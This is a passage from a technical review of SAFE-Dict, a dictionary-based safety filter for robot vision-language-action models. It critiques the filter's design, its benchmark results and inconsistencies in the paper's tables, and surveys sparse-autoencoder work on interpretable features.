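|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm forward | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.46 |
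| 1 cm forward | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4.69 |
| 2 cm back | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.68 |

If the model picks the token with the highest score, the arm now moves 1 cm towards the stove instead of 3 cm, so it would still get there, but later. If the fastest token had an overlap of 0.3, its score would be 4.84 and the movement wouldn't change. With other overlaps, the subtraction could make the arm faster. Wen and colleagues derive the gasoline direction from sentences that mention gasoline, so nothing in its construction ties it to slower or safer movements.

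To stop the robot, the model would have to output tokens for no shift or rotation on any axis and no change to the gripper. The subtraction might produce this combination by chance, but it might also open the gripper and drop the can on the burner. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes unless the benchmark counts the drop as dangerous behaviour. The sharp fall in that rate on Libero-Harm shows that the subtraction interferes with the tasks, but not what the robot does instead.

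The choice of layer also limits the filter's influence. OpenVLA computes seven tokens per action, each with its own hidden state, while Wen and colleagues' formula has one h for the whole action. Later tokens don't read the last layer's output directly, so a filter that changes that output can affect them only by changing which token the model chooses. PaCE works on several layers in succession, so later layers can process the altered state and the effect can build up.

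The point of intervention is less clear for π0.5. Wen and colleagues describe it in general terms as the final decoder layer, before the action head. But π0.5's language model and action expert each have a final layer, and they don't specify which one the filter should change.

If the filter changes the language model's final output, this may not directly affect the robot's movement. In the design that π0.5 inherits from π0, the action expert attends to the language model's internal layers and doesn't use its final output. The change could still alter the subtask that π0.5 generates as text, for example from "pick up the jerry can" to "pick up the bowl", which would redirect the whole movement, possibly to something harmless.

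A filter that changes the action expert has to handle many more hidden states. With ten refinement steps and fifty actions per chunk, the last layer produces 500. Subtracting the same component at every step would shift the finished movement by roughly the full amount, and subtracting it at only one step would shift it by about a tenth. Either change would offset the movement in some direction without stopping the robot. The builders would also have to learn the dictionary from these hidden states, which depend on random noise and the coming movement as well as on the objects in the scene.

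### Weakening or stopping

Wen and colleagues prefer attenuation to a hard stop because the robot can continue with the harmless part of its task. Their evidence comes from the household benchmark IS-Bench, where a safety prompt cut the share of completed tasks from 66.5% to 29.8%, while the filter cut it only to 59.2%. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how firmly each method intervenes, because the prompt makes the model cautious from the beginning and in every scene, while the filter acts only when the score is high. Testing whether attenuating is better than stopping would require comparing two filters with the same score and threshold, one that attenuates and one that halts the robot.

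Whether halting or attenuation is better probably depends on what the robot is doing. Before the robot has touched the gasoline, halting does little harm and has a predictable result. It also alerts the operator, whereas attenuation can go unnoticed unless the software records it. But if the robot is holding a pot of boiling water above someone's arm, halting leaves that person in danger. Attenuation keeps the robot moving, but nobody can predict where, because the altered hidden state may be unlike any that occurred in training.

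SAFE-Dict's algorithm also keeps no memory between steps. At the next step, the camera still shows the can, the instruction still mentions the stove, and the filter starts again from the unaltered hidden state. It may fire a hundred times in a row and treat every alarm the same way. A designer could add a rule that halts the arm or calls a person when the score stays high for several seconds.

Text models can also refuse requests, and a rival defence builds on this ability. *Concept Enhancement Engineering*, or CEE (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), strengthens the model's own reaction to dangerous requests instead of weakening dangerous concepts. Yang, Lin and colleagues write about ten harmful tasks for each of 32 safety concepts, translate them into seven languages and record the hidden states these requests produce. For each concept, they compute a principal component of these states,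 which is meant to capture the model's built-in safety response. At run time, CEE takes the part of the hidden state that lies within the space of these 32 directions and rotates it towards the safety response, without changing its length or the rest of the hidden state.

CEE has no trigger, so it acts on early tokens whether or not the request is dangerous. The probability that it acts starts at 1 and decays, and it stops acting after a cutoff such as 16 tokens. Acting on harmless requests may be one reason for its side effects. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, LLaVA-OneVision's score fell from 63.5% to 23.8% and Qwen2-VL's from 67.3% to 23.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yang and colleagues describe the impact as limited, which fits only the third model they tested, whose score fell from 63.2% to 57.8%. A threshold like SAFE-Dict's should avoid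 much of this damage as long as harmless inputs stay below it.

CEE's approach would be hard to transfer to OpenVLA because it targets language models that plan for a robot and have learned to decline requests. OpenVLA was trained to imitate demonstrations, and presumably in none of them was the right response to do nothing. SAFE-Dict was tested on both kinds of model. When it weakens the concept "gasoline" in a planning model, the model may write a refusal or a different plan, but OpenVLA's next token is still a movement.

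### The time it takes

Wen and colleagues report one timing result. On RoboPAIR, a set of attacks on robots controlled by language models, LLaVA took 312 seconds per episode with the filter and 328 seconds without it. The filter adds a calculation and removes none, so this difference doesn't mean that it saves time.

The two figures probably don't come from the same experiment. In 2025, Yang and colleagues published 327.89 seconds for the undefended model and 1,301.71, 435.57 and 296.00 seconds for three defences. The SAFE-Dict paper gives the same four values, to the hundredth of a second. Its attack scores for these models also match Yang and colleagues' scores multiplied by ten, although the original scores are ratings on a ten-point scale, not percentages. Wen and colleagues seem to have copied the comparison values and measured only their own filter, perhaps on different hardware.

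Even on the same hardware, total time would be a poor measure of the filter's speed, because LLaVA writes text in this test and the total depends on how much it writes. A defence that shortens answers can appear faster than no defence. In another test by Yang and colleagues, CEE cut LLaVA's time from 9 minutes 31 seconds to 2 minutes 2 seconds, which is hard to explain unless the model wrote much less. Neither paper's totals show the delay per hidden state, which is what matters for a robot that has to move several times a second.

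The delay could well be small. The main step of the decomposition multiplies the hidden state by the dictionary, which takes about 524,000 multiplications (4,096 × 128). The solver then repeats much smaller calculations until the coefficients settle. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and needs at least one multiplication per token for nearly all of them, so the main step would add less than 0.01% to the multiplications per token. In practice, starting the calculation and moving data may take longer than the arithmetic.

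A larger dictionary makes the delay noticeable. Luo and colleagues measured 0.411 seconds for one elastic-net decomposition in PaCE, whose dictionary has thousands of concepts. OpenVLA produces about six actions a second, so a decomposition that long would take more time than two actions. A greedy method, which adds one concept at a time until it reaches a fixed number, took only 0.045 seconds with 50 concepts, but the chatbot's safety score dropped from 72.0% to 63.1%.

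SAFE-Dict has to run the decomposition at every step because the trigger depends on the coefficients. Its threshold therefore protects harmless tasks from interference but saves hardly any computing time. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* proposes running lightweight monitors all the time and starting interventions that take more computation only when the monitors detect a violation. One monitor is a small probe that predicts from the hidden state which object the robot is about to grasp. A similar arrangement could help if SAFE-Dict's dictionary grew to the size of PaCE's.

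### What changed between the two versions

The original version, which Wen (2026) submitted on 2 February under the title *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models*, describes a different filter. Its main text and the algorithm in its appendix don't agree with each other either:

| Step | Original, main text | Original, appendix algorithm | Revised version |
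|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sum of harm weight times signed coefficient | Size of each harmful coefficient separately, without weights | Sum of harm weight times size of coefficient |
| Concepts weakened | All harmful ones | Harmful ones above the threshold | The eight with the largest contributions |
| Remainder | Dropped | Optional | Kept |

These rules can lead to opposite decisions. If principal component analysis returned the gasoline direction with its sign reversed, the coefficient in the example would be −0.895. With signed coefficients, the score would then be −0.805 + 0.148, or about −0.66, and the filter would not act even though gasoline and a stove were present. The other two rules would still trigger it. If scissors had a coefficient of 0.9 and a weight of 0.65, the appendix algorithm would weaken them because 0.9 exceeds 0.85, but their weighted contribution of 0.585 would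 not be enough to trigger either of the rules that use a sum.

Dropping the remainder would be the most drastic of the differences. The model would continue with Dz′ alone, losing about 97% of the dimensions in OpenVLA's hidden state. The appendix algorithm runs the rebuilding step whether or not any concept is above the threshold, so this loss would occur even when the scene is just a bowl on an empty table. The robot probably could not place the bowl accurately.

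Yet the headline results are identical in both versions, down to the margins of error, and Wen and colleagues don't explain which formula produced them. Perhaps their software always worked as the revised version describes, and the original text was wrong. This would fit the share of ordinary tasks the models still completed, since they probably couldn't have completed as many with a filter that left out the remainder. Or Wen and colleagues may have changed the method and kept the old figures. The heading of the trigger step in the revised algorithm still includes the word "signed", although the formula below it uses absolute values.

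The software could show which formula was used, but Wen and colleagues don't appear to have released it, and there seems to be no third version of the paper. For now, anyone who wants to reproduce the results has to choose a formula and check whether the numbers match.

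## What did the tests of the filter find?

In tests by Wen and colleagues, two robot models carried out about 85% of dangerous tasks without the SAFE-Dict filter and fewer than 10% with it. The filter lowered their success on harmless tasks by less than three percentage points. These results come from Libero-Harm, the only one of four test sets in which the filter ran inside vision-language-action models. In the other three, it ran inside vision-language models that plan in words or commands, while other software controls the movement. None of the tests used a physical robot.

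| Test | What it measures | Model | Figure reported | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-Harm | Whether a simulated robot arm carries out an openly dangerous instruction | OpenVLA (robot model) | Attack success rate | 84.7% | 7.8% |
| Libero-Harm | The same | π0.5 (robot model) | Attack success rate | 86.3% | 9.1% |
| Harmless tasks, for comparison | Whether the arm completes the task | OpenVLA (robot model) | Task success rate | 78.6% | 75.8% |
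| Harmless tasks, for comparison | The same | π0.5 (robot model) | Task success rate | 79.4% | 76.9% |
| BadRobot | Whether a planner gives in to manipulated instructions | Llama-3.2-Vision (planner) | Attack success rate | 73.83% | 6.30% |
| BadRobot | The same | Qwen2-VL (planner) | Attack success rate | 29.52% | 5.43% |
| RoboPAIR | Whether a planner produces dangerous robot commands under attack | LLaVA (planner) | Attack success rate | 50.30% | 19.50% |
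| IS-Bench | Whether a planner completes ordinary chores that involve hazards | Qwen2.5-VL (planner) | Task success rate | 66.5% | 59.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the filter cut attack success rates by "over 70%". As a share of the original rate, the cut was about 90% for both robot models on Libero-Harm, 91% and 82% on BadRobot, and 61% on RoboPAIR, the only result below the claimed figure. In percentage points, only the Libero-Harm cuts exceed 70.

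### Dangerous words in a harmless scene

LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as placing a mug on a plate. Wen and colleagues built Libero-Harm by taking tasks from two parts of LIBERO, Libero-10 and Libero-90, and changing a few words in each instruction. An instruction to place a container on a stove, for example, becomes dangerous if it describes the container as full of gasoline. Other instructions are to put a poisoned mug on a plate or a metal mug in a microwave. The hazards also include sharp, heavy or unstable objects, and things that are harmless on their own but dangerous together.

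A dangerous episode is the original task with an unusual description in the instruction. The simulated objects stay the same, so the container holds no gasoline and nothing can explode. An attack presumably counts as successful when the arm completes the original movements.

This would explain why the unprotected models carried out so many dangerous tasks, but not why they did slightly better on these than on harmless ones. OpenVLA completed 84.7% of the dangerous tasks and 78.6% of the harmless ones, and π0.5 shows the same gap. A mention of gasoline is unlikely to make a robot more skilful, so the two sets probably differ in their tasks or in how success is defined. Wen and colleagues don't appear to state how many tasks or episodes either set contains.

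With the filter on, OpenVLA failed to carry out 92% of the dangerous tasks, but the attack success rate doesn't show whether it avoided the danger or just moved badly. The arm might have set the can down far from the stove, closed its gripper two centimetres to the side, or dropped the can next to the lit burner, which would be an emergency if the can held real gasoline.

A safety prompt cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 84.7% to 41.2%, but some of that drop may have occurred only because the robot no longer understood its instruction. OpenVLA can't refuse, and its training demonstrations presumably came with short commands and no warnings.

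OpenVLA lost only 2.8 points on harmless tasks, which rules out the explanation that the filter disrupts every movement. The filter either did not act in most harmless episodes or did little damage when it did. But a filter that recognised the word "gasoline" and then sent the arm off course would produce the same pair of results.

A test could separate the two explanations by subtracting a random vector of the same length, instead of the dangerous concepts, whenever the score exceeds the threshold. If the attack success rate still fell to about 8%, disturbance would be enough to explain the result. If it stayed near 85%, the choice of direction would matter. Wen and colleagues did test weakening one named concept at a time, but they again counted how many dangerous tasks the robot completed, not what it did instead. Recording where each object ended up would help in both experiments.

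Libero-Harm also doesn't test the main advantage of reading a hidden state, which is that the state can combine the instruction with the image. The camera never shows gasoline or poison, so all the evidence of danger is in the instruction. A list of suspicious words and word pairs, such as "metal" with "microwave", might separate the dangerous tasks from the harmless ones just as well. Testing the advantage would require giving the same ordinary command, such as "put the can on the stove", in two scenes that differ only in the label on the can.

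### Treating every concept as dangerous

When Wen and colleagues gave every concept a harm weight of 1, so that the weights no longer marked which concepts were dangerous, the attack success rate on Libero-Harm rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%, a difference smaller than the margin of error of either result. If SAFE-Dict works by singling out dangerous concepts, the rate should have risen much more.

The invented scene used to explain the trigger score also shows the effect of equal weights. Its coefficients were 0.895 for gasoline, 0.495 for the stove and 0.695 for the bowl. Without the gasoline, the original weights give a score of about 0.15, well below the threshold of 0.85. If every concept has a weight of 1 and counts as harmful, the stove and the bowl alone give a score of 1.19, which triggers the filter. The filter then weakens the eight strongest concepts, whatever they are. In a scene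 with gasoline, these would include the gasoline, but also the bowl and most other things the robot needs to track.

A filter like this should stop dangerous tasks because it interferes with nearly everything. So the 7.8% figure alone doesn't show that the original filter picked out the hazards. Showing that requires results from harmless tasks, where a selective filter should do much less damage.

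Equal weights lowered task success from 59.2% to 52.1% on IS-Bench, but that test used a different model and different tasks. Wen and colleagues don't report OpenVLA's success on harmless LIBERO tasks with equal weights. If it were close to zero, the 8.4% would come from a robot that hardly works. If it were still around 75%, the filter would be distinguishing dangerous from harmless episodes without any information about danger, and something other than the harm weights would have to explain how.

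Another variant gave all harmful concepts the same weight and ignored the rest. Its attack success rate was 9.6%, slightly higher than when harmless concepts such as bowls and towels also had weight, and its task success on IS-Bench was 57.8%. So most of the protection for ordinary tasks comes from limiting the filter to harmful concepts. Giving those concepts different weights adds 1.4 points to task success.

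### Planners under attack

BadRobot measures how often manipulated instructions lead a planner to dangerous behaviour, such as poisoning someone, starting a fire or misusing a tool. Wen and colleagues used it to compare SAFE-Dict with CEE, the defence that strengthens a model's reaction to dangerous requests. For Llama-3.2-Vision, the attack success rate was 63.59% with CEE and 6.30% with SAFE-Dict. For Qwen2-VL, the rates were close, at 7.72% with CEE and 5.43% with SAFE-Dict.

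CEE can only strengthen a model's existing reaction against a request. Without any defence, 73.83% of the attacks on Llama-3.2-Vision succeeded, so it may have had little reaction for CEE to strengthen. SAFE-Dict doesn't need the model to have this reaction, which would be an advantage for models with weak safety training.

The BadRobot results don't include a matching figure for harmless requests, so they don't show whether the two models could still plan tasks such as setting a table. IS-Bench provides a figure of this kind, but for a different model.

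RoboPAIR measures whether a model that controls a robot produces dangerous commands when the attack takes effect close to the point where it writes them. Wen and colleagues tested LLaVA and also list results for SmoothLLM and PARDEN, two defences developed for language models:

| Defence | Attack success | Valid commands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.30% | 66.00% |
| SmoothLLM | 33.37% | 52.68% |
| PARDEN | 27.17% | 77.31% |
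| CEE | 20.25% | 53.22% |
| SAFE-Dict | 19.50% | 73.52% |

SAFE-Dict leads CEE by only 0.75 points on attack success, barely more than its own margin of 0.65. Its lead is much larger on valid commands, which are those in a form the robot's software can execute. A refusal in plain English would presumably count as invalid, so the result suggests that LLaVA often responded with different, less dangerous commands, which would be the aim of attenuation. But valid commands still make the robot move, so it would be useful to know what the new ones did.

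The percentages for the undefended model and the rival defences seem to be Yang and colleagues' ten-point ratings multiplied by ten. If SAFE-Dict's score is also such a rating, its responses averaged 1.95 out of 10, which doesn't mean that one attack in five succeeded. If it is instead the percentage of attacks that succeeded, it can't be compared with the other scores, and the 61% reduction and narrow lead over CEE would be meaningless.

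### Chores with hazards along the way

BadRobot and RoboPAIR consist of attacks, but most requests to a household robot are harmless. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a planner can complete such requests safely. It has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks and runs in OmniGibson, a physics simulator. The planner receives images of the room and chooses one of 18 skills, such as opening something or placing one object on another. The simulator carries out the skill and returns the result to the planner.

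Some hazards appear only during the task. A planner that has to put an apple on a plate may find, after opening the cabinet, that the plate is dirty. For each risk, Lu and colleagues specify a safety condition and the action that triggers it. Some conditions must be met before the risky action, such as cleaning the plate before putting the apple on it. Others, about three quarters of the total, must be met afterwards, such as turning off the stove after using it to cook noodles.

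The benchmark reports a success rate, which doesn't account for safety, and a safe success rate, which counts only tasks in which the planner reaches the goal and meets all the safety conditions along the way. Safety recall is the share of triggered safety conditions that the planner meets. Lu and colleagues also ask the planner to name the risks in advance and call the share it identifies "safety awareness".

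Every safe success is also a success, so the safe success rate can't be higher than the success rate. But in the SAFE-Dict paper, Wen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL with the filter completed 59.2% of the tasks and safely completed 72.5%. A different definition of safe success can't explain the contradiction, because theirs also requires the planner to reach the task goal.

The next table shows a related error. It compares the SAFE-Dict paper's figures for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with Lu and colleagues' original benchmark results.

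| Measure | Lu and colleagues, general safety reminder | Lu and colleagues, prompt to reason about risks first | SAFE-Dict paper, safety prompt | SAFE-Dict paper, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.5% | 49.1% | 29.8% | 59.2% |
| Safe success rate | 27.3% | 29.8% | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| Safety recall, all conditions | 42.0% | 67.9% | 52.7% | 57.8% |
| Safety recall, before the risky action | 19.4% | 52.7% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
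| Safety recall, after the risky action | 53.2% | 73.3% | 42.7% | 52.0% |
| Safety awareness | – | 42.7% | – | – |

The column for the safety prompt repeats the numbers in Lu and colleagues' column for the reasoning prompt, but each is one row too high. The first number, 49.1%, is therefore missing, and the last, 42.7%, has moved from safety awareness to safety recall. The SAFE-Dict paper's column for the undefended model, which the table leaves out, matches Lu and colleagues' column for the general reminder. So the "undefended" planner already had an instruction to consider possible hazards.

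Wen and colleagues probably copied both columns from the benchmark paper, since new runs would be unlikely to match every decimal. Their table gives margins of error of 0.3 to 0.6 points for these values, while Lu and colleagues' table has none. If the values are copies, the margins can't describe the spread of Wen and colleagues' own runs.

The shifted column weakens the paper's case for attenuation, which rests on the low task success of 29.8% with the safety prompt. The correct figure is 49.1%, so the prompt lowers task success by 17.4 points instead of 36.7. The filter still lowers it less, by 7.3 points, but the gap between the two methods shrinks from about 29 points to about 10.

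It is harder to tell whether the filter's own column contains the same error, but its 59.2% success rate is probably in the right row. When Wen and colleagues made the sparsity penalty so small that the filter had little effect on attacks, the reported success rate on IS-Bench was 65.0%. That is close to the undefended success rate of 66.5% and far from the undefended *safe* success rate of 27.3%, so the values labelled "success rate" probably do measure task success.

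The 72.5% could then be the overall safety recall, with the rest of the column shifted as well. In that case, the filter's four remaining values would each be 5 to 9 points above those for the reasoning prompt, which is plausible, but the paper would contain no safe success rate for the filter. Or the column's labels could be in the right order and the 72.5% wrong for some other reason. The recall figures are consistent with both readings, because overall recall has to lie between the values for the two kinds of condition, and it does either way.

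A single misprint is unlikely, because the safe success rate also exceeds the success rate in the paper's tests of other settings. With equal harm weights, for instance, the safe success rate is 65.0% and the success rate is 52.1%. If 59.2% is the true success rate, safe success with the filter was at most 59.2%, so it could have been better or worse than the undefended planner's 27.3%.

Even without the contradiction, 72.5% would be surprisingly high. When Lu and colleagues told the same version of Qwen2.5-VL exactly which safety conditions to meet, which SAFE-Dict does not do for its planner, it safely completed 45.3% of the tasks. The best model given this help, GPT-4o, safely completed 67.5%.

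It is also unclear how the filter could make a planner take more precautions. Suppose the task is to cook noodles and there is a bottle of oil on the stove. A safe planner would move the oil before turning on the burner. SAFE-Dict would weaken "oil" and "stove" in the hidden state, which should, if anything, make the planner less likely to move the bottle. Lu and colleagues found that planners mostly fail because they don't detect risks, and that they do much better when told what to look out for.

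Safety recall could still rise if the filter made the planner avoid risky actions. Suppose a planner triggers ten conditions and meets two, for a recall of 20%. If the filter blocks the eight actions whose conditions the planner would have violated, the planner triggers only two conditions and meets both. Recall rises to 100%, although the planner takes no additional precautions. But this wouldn't help with the noodles, because a planner that never turns on the stove fails the task. Safe success could rise this way only where the planner can reach the goal without the risky action.

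Task success fell by 7.3 points on IS-Bench and by less than three points on the harmless LIBERO tasks. This may be because a filter that weakens dangerous concepts will sometimes interfere with harmless requests that involve a hazard, such as cooking noodles on a hot stove, even when the robot could carry them out safely.

### How much the settings matter

Wen and colleagues also varied the filter's settings one at a time. In the next table, the middle value in each row is the default.

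| Setting | Values | Attack success, BadRobot | Task success, IS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty α | 0.0001 / 0.01 / 0.1 | 60.0% / 6.0% / 12.0% | 65.0% / 59.2% / 52.0% |
| Penalty on squares β | 0 / 0.0005 / 0.01 | 5.8% / 6.0% / 9.5% | 58.0% / 59.2% / 55.0% |
| Concepts in the dictionary | 32 / 128 / 256 | 10.8% / 6.0% / 5.7% | 62.8% / 59.2% / 58.3% |
| Sentences per concept | 10 / 40 / 80 | 9.6% / 6.0% / 5.8% | 61.8% / 59.2% / 58.8% |
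| Concepts weakened after an alarm | 1 / 8 / 32 | 8.2% / 6.0% / 5.8% | 60.1% / 59.2% / 58.0% |

The BadRobot figures must come from Llama-3.2-Vision, because Qwen2-VL gave in to only 29.52% of the attacks even without a filter.

Lowering the trigger threshold or strengthening the attenuation stops more attacks but interferes more with ordinary tasks. Wen and colleagues found the best balance at a threshold of about 0.85 and an attenuation strength of about 0.6, the values they use elsewhere.

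The sparsity penalty has by far the largest effect. As it rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, both attack success and task success fell, as if the filter were intervening more. This is unexpected because a heavier penalty shrinks the coefficients, which should make the filter fire less often. Wen and colleagues explain that a heavier penalty separates the concepts more sharply. With a light penalty and overlapping directions, the method may describe gasoline as a mixture of many concepts, and weakening eight of them would leave part of the hazard in place.

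This could explain why attacks succeed when the penalty is light, but it doesn't fit the results when the penalty is heavy. When the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.1, more attacks got through, as expected if the filter fired less often. But a filter that fires less often should also interfere less with ordinary tasks, and task success fell to 52.0%. Perhaps the mixture had become so coarse that the filter often misclassified harmless things as dangerous. Data on how often the filter fired at each setting would help explain the results.

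Even with a dictionary of only 32 concepts, the filter cut attack success from 73.83% to 10.8%, although BadRobot covers hazards as different as poison, fire and misused tools, and some of the 32 concepts were presumably harmless. Weakening one concept after each alarm was nearly as effective as weakening eight. A few broad concepts, such as "toxic" or "knife", may cover most of the attacks, or weakening almost any strong concept may be enough to disrupt a dangerous plan, as the result with equal weights suggests.

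Wen and colleagues chose the default settings using BadRobot, RoboPAIR and IS-Bench, the same benchmarks they use for their main results. This overlap usually makes a method look somewhat better than it would on new tasks. For most settings the effect is probably small, because nearby values give similar results. For example, doubling the dictionary to 256 concepts changes attack success by 0.3 points and task success by 0.9.

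Wen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.85 for all six models in the tests, from OpenVLA to Qwen2.5-VL. But the right threshold depends on the scale of a model's hidden states, which six separately trained models are unlikely to share. Either the software adjusts the hidden states before scoring them, or the filter is much more sensitive in some models than in others. Anyone who installed the filter in a seventh model would first need a set of dangerous test tasks to find a suitable threshold.

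## Do the learned directions mean and cause what their names say?

A filter that weakens the "gasoline" direction assumes that the direction's coefficient is high when gasoline is involved and low otherwise, and that changing the coefficient changes what the robot does with the gasoline. The first assumption can be true without the second, because the coefficient can track whether gasoline is involved without affecting the robot's actions.

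Much of the evidence on both claims comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of directions from a model's hidden states without being given a list of concepts. People try to name the directions afterwards.

### Learning a dictionary without names

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a hidden state h into one coefficient per feature and sets negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction u by its coefficient c and adds up the results to get a copy of the hidden state, ĥ:

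c = max(0, Wh + b),  ĥ = b′ + c₁u₁ + … + c_M u_M.

Training adjusts the weights W, the offsets b and b′ and the directions themselves to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(c₁ + … + c_M).

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises large coefficients, as in SAFE-Dict's decomposition. But here training also adjusts the directions, which SAFE-Dict fixes before the decomposition starts.

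Suppose that closing the gripper always adds (1, 0) to a hidden state with two numbers. The single direction (1, 0) can rebuild this change with a coefficient of 1. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can also rebuild it together, but each needs a coefficient of 0.71, for a total of 1.42. Training favours the single direction because its total is smaller, and a person who looks at when that direction is active may recognise the closing gripper.

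However, the loss doesn't depend on whether a direction is meaningful. If the same kitchen appears in hundreds of frames, a direction for that one kitchen also lowers the loss on those frames.

For each collection of LIBERO tasks, Ahmed and colleagues trained MIND's OpenVLA dictionary on three to four million vectors from layer 20 of the network's 32 layers. They chose λ to keep about 50 features active at a time. On one collection, the dictionary's reconstructions missed 19.5% of the variation in the training frames and 22.3% when the robot started from new positions. No feature represents that missing fifth, so a filter using this dictionary couldn't detect anything in it.

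### General and memorised features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained autoencoders on several layers of π0.5 and OpenVLA. Their version keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, 100 in π0.5's language model, and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no λ. A small extra term in the loss revives features that have stopped firing. They train on the average of all token vectors in each frame. Storing every token of a single layer for their 2,000 real-world episodes would have taken about 3.5 terabytes.

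Swann and colleagues inspected 120 randomly chosen features and could match 95 of them (79%) to a recognisable event or visual state. This count includes features that respond to only one scene. For example, a feature that fires throughout the recordings from one office is easy to interpret but won't help in a different office. They call such features memorised, and call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many different episodes.

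To sort thousands of features, they labelled 30 by hand for each dataset and trained a classifier on four measurements. These are the share of episodes in which the feature fires (e), how often it switches on in those episodes (o), its peak strength (a) and the share of an episode that each burst lasts (r). For the simulated LIBERO tasks, the result is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80e + 0.52a − 0.36r),

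where σ converts the sum into a probability. A feature for grasping and placing might switch on twice in 99% of episodes, with a strength of 0.5 and bursts lasting a tenth of the episode. It gets a probability of 0.83.

| Model and recordings | Features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, ten LIBERO tasks | 9,389 | 42 | 0.45% |

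DROID contains recordings of real robot arms in many places. The subset used here has 1,545 tasks, compared with 40 in the LIBERO recordings. Swann and colleagues conclude that more varied training data produces more general features.

The formula can misclassify features that a safety filter needs. Consider a feature that fires once whenever a gasoline can appears, in any kitchen. If cans appear in 5% of episodes and the other values stay the same, the feature's probability of being general is 0.12, so the classifier would label it memorised. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier mislabels some features that seem general but fire rarely. Because hazards are rare in ordinary demonstrations, a low share of general features doesn't show that a model lacks usable hazard features.

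The OpenVLA figure is also less certain than the other two. The classifier behind it was fitted to another model's features. Swann and colleagues also describe their copy of OpenVLA as trained on LIBERO's "Spatial" tasks, but say they recorded its hidden states on the "Goal" tasks. If both descriptions are right, they measured the features on tasks the model wasn't specifically trained for.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) nevertheless reuses the classifier's four measurements, adds three more and uses them to compare VLAs with models that also predict future scenes. Its classifier also learns its categories from a hand-labelled sample.

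### Names that hold on unseen episodes

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the small number of general features to the method of Swann and colleagues, who average over tokens and have a person name each feature after looking at the episodes where it fires. A frame in π0.5 has up to 768 image patches and about 21 other tokens, mostly words. If the signal that the robot is holding the lid appears only at the last word, averaging reduces it to about 1/789 of its strength, while the signal from a wall that fills half the patches keeps about half.

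Averaging may not be the whole explanation, though. Swann and colleagues also trained autoencoders with the words kept separate and the patches averaged for each camera. They found the results promising but "generally less interpretable".

MIND trains on every token separately and names features by a fixed rule. The researchers first list state concepts, which describe the present, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts, which describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator records when each concept is true. The rule then compares these records with the frames on which a feature fires.

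Precision is the share of a feature's firings during which the concept is true. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature fires. A feature gets a concept's name only if it has a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 firings. A feature fires when its activity exceeds a threshold, and the rule is tested with thresholds of zero, 10%, 20% and 30% of the feature's maximum activity. The next table shows the rule applied to an invented feature and the concept "gripper closing next", which is true 2,000 times.

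| Level | Firings | Concept true | Precision | Recall | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 900 | 700 | 0.78 | 0.35 | No |
| Above 10% | 400 | 372 | 0.93 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Above 20% | 200 | 192 | 0.96 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Above 30% | 80 | 79 | 0.99 | 0.04 | No |

If several combinations of concept and level pass, a feature takes its name from the one with the highest recall, which for this feature is at the 10% level. It must then pass again, with the same name and level, on episodes that were not used to choose them. It must fire in at least five of these episodes, and no single episode may supply more than half of the firings. This last condition rules out a feature that has memorised one scene.

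The recall floor is low enough that a feature can keep its name even if it fails to activate 95% of the time when its concept is present. That's acceptable if the label only needs to be right when the feature activates, but a filter relying on a gasoline feature with this recall would miss most gasoline unless other features detected it.

On OpenVLA, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names when the robot started from new positions, depending on the task collection. That is at most 59 of 16,384 features, or 0.36%. Swann and colleagues classed 0.45% as general, so MIND doesn't show that general features make up more of the dictionary than they found.

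MIND finds more features per layer, with at least 28 reliably named in one layer, while Swann and colleagues found 42 general features across five layers. But the two counts measure different things, because MIND can name only concepts on its list. A feature that reliably recognised steam would go unnamed if steam were not listed. Applying both definitions to the same dictionary would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions and how much from the dictionaries.

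MIND's comparisons with other kinds of direction are more convincing than the count. On OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to single neurons, single coordinates, random directions and a dictionary trained on a copy of the model with random weights. None of these produced a name that held up. On π0.5 in simulation, the dictionaries yielded 42 to 53 named concepts per task, while single coordinates yielded 13 to 16 and random directions 8 to 11. A second OpenVLA dictionary, trained from a different random start, shared 81 to 83% of the named features, and 73% of those had the same name.

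The naming rule can still be too easy to pass. In the part of π0.5 that generates movement on a real robot, 3,231 random directions passed it on one task, for concepts that are true at every action token at once, such as an open hand. The strongest pattern in those hidden states follows the hand command almost perfectly, so many arbitrary directions follow it too. Ahmed and colleagues therefore count these concepts separately. Anyone who names a hazard direction needs the same comparison with random directions, because a signal that is present everywhere can produce a precision of 0.9.

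None of MIND's named concepts is a hazard like gasoline or poison. The closest are features for the object in an image patch. The feature for a basket was right 92% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing from the patch's position. The same procedure could presumably name a gasoline can with enough labelled images of one.

With such labels, however, one could also train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with the weights fitted to detect one concept. Researchers often report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

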